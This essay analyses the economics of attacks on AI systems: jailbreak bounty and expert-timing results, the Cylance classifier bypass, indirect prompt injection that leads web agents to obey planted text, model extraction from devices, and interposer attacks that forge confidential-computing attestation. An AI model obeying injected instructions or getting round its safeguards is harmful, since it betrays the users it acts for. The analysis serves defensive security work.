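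For the first test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They estimate that 183 people actively took part and spent about 4,720 hours, though the total could be anywhere from 3,242 to 7,417. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

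None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and only nine answered more than six. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 per hour of work. But the filters in this test also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is weak evidence about a service people would want to use. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, the model blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts with this version and 14% without filters, but no human testers had tried to break it.

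*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs with eight questions and top bounties of $25,000 to $35,000. The paper calls a jailbreak "high-risk" if it gets the model to answer more than five questions, and universal if it gets the model to answer all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
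| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| A cheap filter, then a better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for the high-risk ones |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for the high-risk one |

The final system refuses 0.05% of ordinary requests and adds only 3.5% as much computing as the first design does. Its security advantage is less certain. At the first design's rate of four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts, testers would expect about 1.1 in 198,000 attempts and would have a 32% chance of finding none. At the third design's rate, they would expect 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks in the same number of attempts, so finding only one is weak evidence that the final system is harder to break.

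The discovery times also understate the cost of a search because they leave out everyone who found nothing. At $100 an hour, 27 hours costs $2,700. But the first design withstood about 174,000 attempts for each universal jailbreak. Testers of the final system made about 114 attempts an hour, and at that pace 174,000 attempts would take about 1,500 hours and cost $150,000. A company that hired people at random to look for a jailbreak should expect to spend closer to $150,000.

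A skilled attacker could spend much less. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in the table therefore applies only to the programme's participants, and a criminal group might have more skilled people.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures this effort by timing the institute's own experts, who have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested. The table also includes figures from a talk in *State of Jailbreaks* by Davies, a member of the institute's team, and from reports on two OpenAI models tested in 2026.

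| Target | Time needed |
|---|---|
| A leading model, biological misuse | 10 minutes, using a known public attack |
| A leading model released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours, using a new attack |
| One model, biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model, other kinds of harm | About 10 minutes |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes to 5 hours |
| GPT-5.5, cyberattacks | 6 hours |
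| GPT-5.6, cyberattacks | Hours, for some of the jailbreaks |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of pre-launch testing.

The rise from 10 minutes to over seven hours is the clearest sign of progress. The six hours for GPT-5.5 don't show that progress has stopped, because the institute was testing a different kind of misuse. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and it partly measures how good the institute's experts have become. The institute expects a novice to take far longer.

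At $100 an hour, seven hours of work costs $700. Forkast reports that OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on NVIDIA's older A100 chip to search automatically for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost over $1 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour. OpenAI's search protects the model against every attacker at once, and each attacker has to find something that OpenAI missed, so the difference in cost doesn't make defence hopeless.

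Spending of this kind seems to matter more than the model's capability. In data from a public competition, the institute found that a model's score on a difficult science test explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Companies have concentrated their spending on a few dangerous subjects, which is why the same model can resist experts for five hours on biological weapons and ten minutes on another subject.

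### After somebody finds one

Once the operator of a hosted model notices a jailbreak, it can ban the people using it and block the jailbreak for everyone. After the institute reported its jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks reported for GPT-5.6, though the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. OpenAI says it checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer work on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

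This fits the combined profit model's assumption that one detection ends the attack everywhere. Suppose a seller spends $700 finding a jailbreak and earns $50 from each customer. If each sale has a 2% chance of leading the operator to the jailbreak, the seller can expect 50 sales and a profit of $1,800. If finding the jailbreak cost $150,000, the seller would need 3,000 sales to break even, and the chance of detection would have to stay below about 0.03% per sale.

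If a fix is so narrow that an hour's work gets the jailbreak working again, the seller pays $100 for another 50 sales. An operator therefore gains more from blocking a family of related attacks than from blocking one text quickly. Fast detection also does little against someone who needs only a few answers and doesn't plan to sell anything, because they may get them before the ban.

Nobody can take back openly released weights. But somebody who runs them privately hardly needs a jailbreak, because basic techniques can cheaply remove the model's refusals, according to the institute. The jailbreak is more useful against companies that host the same open model for customers. Each company has to add its own filter, so an attacker blocked by one can try another.

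### The Cylance bypass

Cylance's antivirus software used a neural network to decide whether a file was malicious. A copy of the network came with the product, so two researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber could study it on their own computers. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how they found a single addition that made most malicious files look harmless. The product scored files from −1,000 (malicious) to 1,000 (harmless), and the addition moved one well-known hacking tool from −852 to 999.

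Two researchers took about a week to bypass Cylance's AI antimalware and write up the work, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. If both worked full time at $100 an hour, the fixed cost was about $8,000. Disguising another file then cost almost nothing, because the attacker didn't have to rewrite the malware.

Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives over 83% for the larger sample. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and said it defeated only one component in certain circumstances. In the company's own tests, the bypass worked 50% of the time, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass*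 (2019) from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws.

CERT/CC thought an attacker would need little effort at either rate. An attacker who has the product can test each disguised file in private and send out only those that get past it, so a 50% failure rate adds a little computing time but doesn't reduce the number of victims.

Skylight Cyber's researchers published on 18 July 2019 without warning BlackBerry Cylance. The company corrected its cloud scoring within three days and began sending updates to customers' computers. CERT/CC dates the patch to 21 July, but Skylight Cyber said the bypass still worked on the home edition on 7 September, 51 days after publication. The company had said the business edition was fixed, a claim the researchers couldn't check. The delay gave attackers far more time against home users than the three-day figure suggests, especially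 since the researchers released the addition itself on 7 September.

CERT/CC expected the fix to stop this particular addition and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the features that remained in the model would almost certainly be enough for attackers to deceive it. It advised customers to use other kinds of protection as well.

One of the researchers suspected that the same process would work on other antivirus products that relied heavily on AI, "but probably not the exact same method". An attacker moving to a second product would save some of the fixed cost but still have to study that product. That study may now be cheaper. Elze, in *The Defensive Stack Is Exposed*, says his consultancy used language models to analyse five commercial security products in days, work that had previously taken skilled people weeks. The consultancy is describing its own work, and the saving may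 be smaller for a product whose maker has hidden its workings well.

### Who would pay for a jailbreak

A malware author can use an antivirus bypass immediately, but it is harder to say who would buy a jailbreak for a language model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a system for rating jailbreaks used in cyberattacks. It scores each one from zero to three on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and to use. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a jailbreak scores zero for added capability if existing tools can do the same job. For example, criminals can already hire services that flood a website with traffic, so they have little reason to pay for a jailbroken model that does it no better. A jailbroken model also competes with open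 models that criminals have stripped of their safeguards.

Some jailbreaks also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two on Claude Opus 4 with a difficult multiple-choice science test, on which guessing would score about 25%. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other, so a buyer of the second would pay for a leading model and get answers only slightly better than chance. According to Penligent, however, jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 seemed to preserve the model's performance on public tests of hacking skill and supported long tasks, which would make them worth much more to a criminal.

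Public jailbreaks are free, so nobody will pay much for one, and they often stop working. In Anthropic's 2025 test, none of the successful reports used well-known universal jailbreaks, although these worked on models without the filters. Public jailbreaks last longer where companies have spent less on defence. The institute's ten-minute success, for example, used a public attack.

There is some demand for jailbreaks despite these limits. Storm-2139, the group Microsoft sued, sold stolen access together with instructions for making forbidden images. Bounties also create legal demand. Someone who can get into Anthropic's programme and earn $35,000 for a jailbreak has no financial reason to sell it to a criminal for less.

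### One text that reaches many agents

With indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't need a buyer for the text, because they can try to take something directly from whoever uses the agent. They also don't need an account with the model's operator, so the operator can't ban them. They plant the text once, and it reaches every agent that reads the page. If a agents read it, a share s of them obey, and each success earns v, then

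expected profit = a · s · v − F.

Suppose an attacker spends $50 to write and plant instructions for shopping agents to recommend a certain product, and earns a 20-cent commission each time an agent follows them. If 10,000 agents read the instructions and 1% follow them, the attacker earns $20 in commission, for a net loss of $30. If 5% follow them, the attacker makes a $50 profit.

Laboratory tests measure only s, under conditions the researchers choose. In the OverThink tests, for instance, the researchers gave the model the hostile text. On the open web, an agent must first find the page and then be able to do something the attacker wants, such as make a payment.

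Field studies have mostly counted planted texts. In 2026, Google searched for known patterns of indirect prompt injection in an archive of the public web that collects two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The search covered blogs, forums and comment sections, but not social media. The security company Forcepoint also found working examples on live websites, as did Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*.

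Most of what Google found looked like pranks or experiments by individual website owners. Other texts were meant to improve a site's ranking, keep AI systems away, steal data or delete files. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's view that one text meant to delete all of a user's files was unlikely to succeed. The number of malicious texts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to daily.dev's *AI threats in the wild*, a summary of Google's post. At that rate, the number would triple in a year.

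These are counts of attempts, not of agents that obeyed. They could also miss the most serious attacks, since a search for known patterns can't find new ones, and many emails and private documents never appear in a public archive. Still, the low quality of the texts Google found suggests that planting text on web pages isn't yet very profitable. If it were, professional criminals would probably have left more signs of it.

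Google expects the attacks to grow as agents become more capable and automation makes attacking cheaper. More capable agents raise v, because users trust them with passwords and money. An operator can lower v by making an agent ask its user before it pays anyone or deletes anything. This check takes the user a few seconds each time and works even against hostile text that no filter recognises, as long as the user reads the question before agreeing.

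## Extracting models from devices in the attacker's hands

Skylight Cyber's researchers could study Cylance's neural network in private because a copy came with the product. Anyone who buys a phone, camera or car with a model inside can do the same, and can also open the device and measure its chips. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues point out in *Leaking at the Edge* that this physical access allows some attacks that aren't feasible in a data centre.

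No operator is watching the device, so its owner can take as long as they like, and the detection probability in the combined profit model is close to zero until they use or sell what they found. They can also buy identical units to practise on and destroy. If a device costs $200, ruining 20 adds $4,000 to the fixed cost, which is a small sum if a million devices hold the same secret.

These advantages don't extend to other people's devices. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI in phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) judge that stealing a model from one's own phone is often practical, but that interfering with a model while someone else uses it requires much stronger assumptions.

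### Copying files and reading memory

The cheapest method is to copy the model out of an app's installation files. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 with a model on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt any model, so an attacker only had to download the app and unpack it. On Google Play, 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 59% and 66% in the Chinese stores. Counted by model instead of by app, 4,254 of 6,522 (65%) were unprotected, although the paper gives this share as 77%.

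Encrypting a model file protects it in storage but not in use, because the app has to decrypt the model before running it. Sun and colleagues wrote a tool that ran apps on a phone and copied the decrypted models from memory. They kept the tool simple to see what a moderately skilled thief could do. The tool worked on 66% of the apps with encrypted models, apparently counting only those they tested. Some developers had encrypted their models several times, but the readable version still appeared in memory.

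The tool recovered 18 different models, which were in use in 347 apps, or about 19 apps per model. App developers often buy the same model from a specialist company instead of training their own. The most widely shared encrypted model, found in 81 apps, performed liveness detection, which checks that a camera is pointed at a real person and not a photograph. Someone who extracted it could search in private for inputs that fool it, then try them on all 81 apps.

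Sun and colleagues estimate that a stolen model could save a competitor up to millions of dollars in licence fees and research. They also found 60 cases of different companies using the same model licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies, and suspect that many of these were illegal. This shows that some companies want models without paying for them, but it is weaker evidence of model extraction, because a company can copy a licence without decrypting anything.

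The survey is partly out of date because it predates phones that run language models. A later study of mobile apps, *DEMISTIFY*, still found the protections insufficient and showed that others could extract and reuse the models. *TZ-LLM* (2025) cites earlier research for the claim that most apps leave their models completely unprotected. In Sun and colleagues' survey, this was true of most models but not of most apps.

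Huang and colleagues are more cautious and call theft "far from trivial" when developers use their own encryption methods and file formats. The thief then has to identify the file before decrypting it. This raises the fixed cost, but the thief pays it only once per format. If an analyst charged $50 an hour and needed 40 hours, extracting a model would cost $2,000, or about $105 per app if 19 apps used the same model.

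Attackers who only want to fool a model may not need to steal it, because many developers adapt public models. Huang and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers identified the public models behind Android apps and used them to build deceptive inputs, which worked on 38 of 53 apps.

### Measuring the chip from outside

An attacker who can't read the model's memory can instead measure the chip's power use and radio emissions, which vary slightly with the numbers it processes. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) measured Google's Edge TPU, a chip that runs small models inside devices. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) measured two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for products such as drones and smart cameras.

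| | TPUXtract | BarraCUDA |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Coral Dev Board with an Edge TPU | Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano |
| Equipment | Radio probe on a motorised table, oscilloscope, devices that time the recordings | Radio probe, oscilloscope, a second identical board to practise on |
| Preparation | Removing the fan and heat sink, finding the best spot for the probe | The same, then 11 to 12 days of recording and aligning signals on the Nano, or 2 days on the Orin Nano |
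| Time after that | About 3 hours per layer | 5 to 6 minutes per weight |
| Recovered | The type and settings of each layer, with 99.91% accuracy across 18 models | Weights from small parts of the first two layers |
| Not recovered | The weights | The rest of the model; the attacker must already know its architecture |

The journalist Nate Nelson wrote in Dark Reading that the equipment for TPUXtract costs "many thousands of dollars". This is a fixed cost, since the attacker can reuse the probe and oscilloscope on other devices.

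In TPUXtract, the attacker records the chip's signal as it runs the unknown model, then runs 5,530 possible versions of the first layer on the same board and picks the one whose signal matches best. They repeat this for each later layer, so a 28-layer model takes about 155,000 trials. Testing every combination of layers would take about 10¹⁰⁵ trials. At three hours per layer, the attack would take three and a half days for this model and about a month for the largest one in the study, which had 242 layers.

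The attacker must be able to run their own models on the board, which a maker could prevent in a finished product. The architecture may also be worth little by itself. All 18 models have published designs, and a company that adapts a public design has little to hide except the weights. The architecture is valuable to a thief mainly because it makes an attack on the weights possible.

BarraCUDA is such an attack. A layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, one step at a time:

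sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ,

where sⱼ is the running total after step j. If the attacker knows the input xⱼ and the previous total, they can try every plausible value of the weight wⱼ. On the Jetson Nano, this means about 35,000 values. For each value, they calculate what the new total would be and predict how strongly the chip should radiate. The right value is the one whose predictions agree best with the recordings, over as many as 20 million of them. The attacker then moves on to the next weight.

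The cost is therefore proportional to the number of weights. Suppose a graphics card for the analysis costs 30 cents an hour. Each weight takes five minutes, so it costs 2.5 cents. A model with one million weights would cost $25,000 and take nine and a half years on one card, or five weeks on 100. A small language model with one billion weights would cost $25 million. Both estimates assume that the attack works as well on deep layers as on the first two, which Horvath and colleagues did not show. They conclude that well-resourced attackers could extract models of moderate size. This seems plausible for a million weights, but attackers would have little reason to spend $25 million on a small language model when several companies give similar ones away.

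*Kraken* (2026) makes such measurements more efficient and points out that an attacker may not need to extract all the weights. For example, if a company adapts a public language model by changing only one million weights, an attacker could download the rest, which at the price above would cut the cost of the theft from $25 million to $25,000. *Kraken* also reports the first evidence that a language model running on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card leaks a signal that an antenna can pick up from further away, but this proof of concept did not steal the model.

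Other recent work doesn't change this assessment much. *Guess My Weight* (2026) uses power measurements to recover a single weight in a more precise number format. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) recovers users' prompts and the models' answers from language models on small devices, but not the weights. Pankner and colleagues similarly recover the inputs to a model on the Edge TPU. The last two attacks are useless to somebody measuring their own device, who already has this data. To spy on others, the attacker has to get equipment close to each victim, so Herley's view that side channels don't scale applies.

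NVIDIA acknowledged the BarraCUDA findings and recommended that users prevent physical access to their devices. A factory can do this by locking up its machines, but the advice doesn't help a company that sells its model inside a product, because the attacker may be a customer.

### Forcing the chip to make mistakes

An attacker can also use *fault injection*, which means disturbing a chip so that it makes a mistake, for example by briefly cutting its voltage. *SoK: A Beginner-Friendly Introduction to Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) lists laser beams, electromagnetic pulses and disturbances of the chip's clock among the other common methods. A fault can change a stored bit or make the chip skip an instruction, and the wrong result may reveal information the chip was meant to keep secret.

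*BarkBeetle* (2025) uses faults to steal decision trees, simple models that classify an input through a series of tests. It demonstrates the attack with voltage faults on a test board. The attack needed extra attempts because these faults are imprecise and often fail. Failure matters little to an attacker who owns the device and can automate the attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 works and each takes a second, a success takes 17 minutes on average.

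A decision tree is far smaller than a language model, so *BarkBeetle* doesn't show that faults could reveal billions of weights. For a large model, a more promising use of faults is to bypass its protections. Researchers have used faults that skip instructions to extract keys and to gain privileges that a device should refuse. If one well-timed fault lets an attacker run their own program on a device, they may be able to copy the whole model from memory without measuring any weights.

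### When a hardware attack scales

A laboratory attack doesn't scale if the attacker has to repeat it on every device. But a single attack can produce something that works on all of them, such as the model itself, a secret they all share, or program code to search for flaws.

Witteman described the last of these routes in *When Hardware Attacks Scale* (2019), a later version of the slides with the profit formula. In the exploitation phase, he writes, repeating a hardware attack is slow and requires some skill, special equipment and proximity to the target, while a software attack can be fast and remote, and a beginner can do it without equipment. He concludes that "scalable attacks need software exploitation".

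Hardware attacks can still enable scalable ones when used in the identification phase. Witteman's conditions are that the maker has encrypted the device's software, and that the software has deep flaws but none an outsider could easily find. The attacker uses the hardware attack once to get the readable code, studies it to find a flaw, and then exploits that flaw on other devices with software alone.

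In one example, an attacker used a hardware weakness in a pay-TV chip to copy its startup program, which is supposed to run only software with a valid signature. The code contained a setting that made it skip the signature check. The attacker needed access to the hardware to find this setting, but not to use it.

Witteman estimates that software has between 0.1 and 10 flaws per 1,000 lines of code and that a person can review 100 lines an hour. Finding one flaw would therefore take 1 to 100 hours on average. At $100 an hour, that is at most $10,000, so getting the code may well cost more than reviewing it. These figures are from 2019, and language models have probably made reviewing code cheaper since.

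The economics of an attack depend heavily on what the devices share, as two hypothetical attacks show. Suppose a manufacturer sells a million devices, each with a secret that unlocks a paid AI feature. A black-market buyer would pay $20 to have the feature unlocked.

| | Different secret in each device | Same secret in every device |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | None | $200,000 |
| Cost per device | $500 | $1 |
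| Value per device | $20 | $20 |
| Profit on 1,000 devices | −$480,000 | −$181,000 |
| Profit on 1 million devices | −$480 million | $18.8 million |
| Devices needed to break even | Never breaks even | 10,527 |

The attacker loses $480 per device if each one has a different secret, but breaks even after unlocking about 1% of the devices if they all share one, even though the first extraction then costs 400 times as much. Doubling the cost of that extraction would raise the break-even point to only 21,053 devices, about 2%. The maker would do better to replace the shared secret quickly, because the attacker would lose $105,000 if an update made the old secret useless after 5,000 sales.

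### Separate keys and protected execution

One remedy is for the maker to encrypt the weights with a different key for each device, so a file from one device won't open on another. This works well for secrets that can differ between devices, such as the code that unlocks a feature.

Separate keys don't protect the weights while the model is running, and the phone's operating system may not either. *FlexServe* (2026) notes that the core of a mobile operating system is large and prone to bugs, and that an attacker who takes control of it can steal the weights during use. *FlexServe* and *TZ-LLM* therefore propose running language models in a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area of the phone's hardware like those used in confidential computing. Arm's TrustZone is a common example.

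Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that most of these environments are too small and slow to run a whole language model. The environments also can't easily use the graphics chip, which 54% of the apps containing models in Sun and colleagues' survey relied on. Many designs therefore keep only the light computation inside the protected environment and send the heavy multiplications to the graphics chip with the weights disguised.

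A simple disguise adds a table of random numbers R to the weights W. The graphics chip receives the input X and the disguised weights, and returns X(W + R). The protected part then recovers the right answer by subtracting:

X(W + R) − XR = XW.

This hides the weights well, but calculating XR takes as much work as calculating XW, so the protected part could just as easily do the original multiplication itself. Designers therefore use disguises that take less work to undo, such as shuffling the columns of W, multiplying each column by a secret number, or adding random numbers in only a few places.

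Zhou and colleagues show that these lightweight disguises leave enough visible for an attacker to match the disguised weights to a public model. For example, doubling a column that contains 3 and 4 gives 6 and 8, which are in the same proportion. If the maker adapted a public model that has a column with 3.1 and 3.9, an attacker can match the two columns because their proportions are so similar. The attacker collects several disguised versions of the weights, compares them with the public model, and repairs the remaining errors by training on a set of the device's answers that is usually less than 1% of the size of the original training set.

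The attack produced close substitutes for the protected models, not exact copies of the weights. Zhou and colleagues tested it on four models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. It defeated several defences published at leading conferences, including one from 2025 by researchers who had broken earlier schemes. The attack should be much cheaper than measuring a chip, because it requires control of the device's software but no probe or oscilloscope. It would be harder if the maker had trained its model from scratch, because the attacker would have no public model to compare it with.

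Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger way to disguise the weights, which made the attacker's copy on average no more accurate than one made without seeing the weights. They tested it only against their original attack, not one adapted to the new disguise, and don't claim that it is secure in general. They also excluded side-channel attacks on the protected part and newer graphics chips that have their own protection.

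### When every device holds the same model

Even a good defence is limited if every device holds the same model. Giving each device its own key stops an attacker from reusing one device's key on another, but every key decrypts the same weights.

| What the maker does | What one successful extraction gives the attacker |
|---|---|
| Same key and same model in every device | The model and a key that works on every device |
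| Separate keys, same model | The model and one device's key |
| Separate keys, and a different hidden mark in each copy of the model | The same, but the mark may show which device the model came from |
| Separate keys, with part of the model on a server | One device's key and an incomplete model |

The maker therefore has to make one extraction cost more than the whole model is worth, not just more than one device's share of that value. If protected execution raised the cost from $2,000 to $200,000, it would deter a competitor who expects to save $50,000 in licence fees, but not one who expects to save $5 million. Selling more devices doesn't make extraction harder, and may make it easier by increasing the supply of cheap second-hand units to experiment on.

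Huang and colleagues treat hidden marks, which don't prevent theft, as a way to prove ownership after other protections have failed. A mark unique to each device would help the maker trace a thief if it knew who bought the device, but a thief can buy a used phone for cash. A thief who extracts the model from two devices could also compare the copies to find the marks.

A maker can release a better model every few months so that stolen copies lose value. How much this helps depends on the method of theft. An attacker who reads models from memory may be able to copy the new one in minutes, while one who measures the chip has to pay to measure every changed weight again. If an update leaves open a cheap way to read the memory, the maker spends more on the update than the thief spends copying it.

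## Physical attacks on cloud servers

Anyone can buy a phone and measure its chip, but cloud servers are kept in locked buildings. Data center staff can still reach the servers, and the customers whose data is on them can't watch what the staff do. Confidential computing lets customers trust the staff less, because the processor encrypts what it writes to main memory. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer, who controls the data.

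The customer also needs to verify remotely that the protection is switched on, and does this through attestation. The processor holds a secret attestation key, and the processor's manufacturer has signed a certificate for that key. When a program starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of it and signs a report containing the fingerprint. The customer checks the signature and the certificate, compares the fingerprint with that of the expected program, and only then sends any data.

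AI companies can use attestation to protect both prompts and weights. A user's device can encrypt a prompt so that only a machine that has passed attestation can read it. A company that runs its model on rented servers can store the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to such machines. Both uses depend on the attestation key staying secret, because someone who copies it can sign a report for a computer with no protection.

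### Three attacks on server memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module. In the table, SGX and TDX are Intel's versions of confidential computing, and SEV-SNP is AMD's.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
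| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer type |
| Processors | Intel with SGX, AMD with SEV-SNP | Intel's 3rd-generation Xeon with SGX | Intel's 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD's Zen 5 EPYC |
| What the interposer does | Redirects memory traffic | Records memory traffic | Records memory traffic |
| What the attacker gets | Access to protected memory | An SGX attestation key | The Intel key behind SGX and TDX attestation; signing keys from a protected program on AMD |

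The price for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, one of the universities that developed it, and the list of Intel processors comes from Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). WireTap took less than 45 minutes to extract its key, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built the interposer in *TEE.fail* (2026) with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

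WireTap and TEE.fail work because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. Suppose a program signs a message using a table of 16 numbers, and four bits of a secret number determine which entry it looks up each time. The attacker can't read the entries but can record each one's encrypted form. When the program later uses an entry, the attacker recognises it and learns four bits. After 64 lookups, the attacker has the whole 256-bit secret and can calculate the signing key from it. TEE.fail obtained Intel's key by observing only one signature.

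The attack also required changes to the server's operating system. The interposer could watch only one memory channel, so the researchers moved the data they wanted onto that channel and forced the processor to fetch it from memory. A cleaner who plugged in an interposer would therefore learn little without help from someone who controlled the server's software.

Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which lets the attacker reach protected data through the unprotected address. BadRAM, a similar attack by the same team in 2024, used $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes that check for duplicate addresses when the server starts, but Battering RAM's interposer bypasses them.

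### Borrowing an NVIDIA attestation

Large models mostly run on graphics chips, which have their own memory, and NVIDIA's chips can produce their own attestations. The interposers monitor the main processor's memory, so they don't read weights directly from the graphics chip. Chuang and colleagues got around this by using the stolen Intel key to forge a report for an unprotected computer and presenting a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. The unprotected computer passed NVIDIA's check while running a chat program for a language model.

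The user of such a service would believe that nobody else could read their prompts. A forger could also use this method to steal weights, without touching any of the company's servers, if the company's key service sent the decryption key to every machine that passed attestation.

### What Intel and AMD say

Neither Intel nor AMD treats these attacks as faults in its product. Intel says that its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and that it stated this in 2021. It doesn't plan to issue a CVE, the identifier normally given to a security flaw. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope.

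The companies' position is consistent with their documentation, but many customers use confidential computing because they don't want to trust whoever holds the machine. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) pointed out this mismatch months before the attacks became public. Attestation shows that the hardware is genuine, but it doesn't show who has physical access to it.

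Intel recommends an integrity mode, available on its 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode detects changes to memory, so it should do little against an interposer that only records memory traffic. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory. An older version of SGX for PCs varied the encryption with each write, but it supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, and Intel wanted servers to support a terabyte. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic.

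*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes how to extract the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's older EPYC Milan server processors using software alone. The attackers first exploit a flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware, which lets them run their own code on its security processor, and then read the seed through a second flaw. This is potentially worse than an attack that requires an interposer, because someone who already controls a server's software may be able to do it without physical access to the machine.

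### When a cheap physical attack scales

Battering RAM's interposer costs about as much as the gadget that opened hotel locks, and it also requires physical access to each target. If an attacker has to pay an employee $20,000 for each server the employee tampers with, the attack fails Herley's test for scalability, however cheap the interposer is.

A stolen attestation key changes this calculation because it is a small file that the attacker can copy and use anywhere. The attacker can buy a server and extract its key at home, without entering a data centre. Suppose the interposer and the work of learning to use it cost $21,000, and a suitable second-hand server costs $10,000. The attacker then uses the key to pose as trusted hardware, and earns $50 from each customer who sends data. If each use has a 0.1% chance of exposing the key, the attacker can use it 1,000 times on average and earn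 $50,000, which more than covers the $31,000 spent.

Once detected, the attacker can no longer use that key but can buy another server for $10,000 and extract a new one. This is worthwhile as long as d is below $50/$10,000, or 0.5%. At 1%, a key would earn only $5,000 on average.

These sums assume that customers send data to the attacker's machine. An attacker can arrange this most easily on open networks that accept any computer with a valid attestation, as many blockchain projects do. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator on BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars a month for users of the Ethereum blockchain, could extract secrets and trade ahead of others undetected. On another network, Secret, every validating computer holds the same master key, so extracting a key from one exposed the whole network, as with shared secrets in consumer devices. To deceive a large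 cloud company's customers, an attacker would also have to divert their traffic.

### Checking who owns the machine

Each processor has a unique number, and the maker's certificate ties the attestation key to that number, so a forger who copies the key can't claim to be a different processor. Customers can reject keys stolen from machines elsewhere by accepting only processors they know are in a trusted building. The table lists ways to do this, based mainly on a comparison by Sakurai, who works for the company that proposes TEE Anchor.

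| Check | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved processors | The customer or operator | Somebody has to keep the list up to date |
| AMD's VLEK, a key issued for one cloud provider | AMD and the provider | AMD processors only |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner or another party that signs for it | Intel processors only |
| TEE Anchor | The owner | A prototype |
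| Data Center Execution Assurance | The chip maker and the data-centre operator | Depends on a separate security module, and adds about 0.3 to 0.55 seconds |
| Proof of Cloud | Several organisations with a shared register | Costly registration, including visits to the machine |

TEE Anchor adds about five milliseconds to a check, which barely slows honest customers. It makes a forger's $10,000 server useless, so the forger has to get at a machine on the trusted owner's premises. The scheme can't detect tampering there, and Sakurai excludes such attacks from its scope. Any check that relies on the owner's word has the same limitation. Customers adopted confidential computing so that they wouldn't have to trust the operator, but these checks require some of that trust again.

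Keys can also be revoked. Intel's *Attestation Services* lists revoked certificates among the data Intel publishes for people who check attestations. But somebody has to notice the theft first, and KU Leuven says Battering RAM leaves no trace. The best clue may be the forged reports. They all carry the number of the processor that the key came from, so a processor that seems to be in several data centres at once should arouse suspicion.

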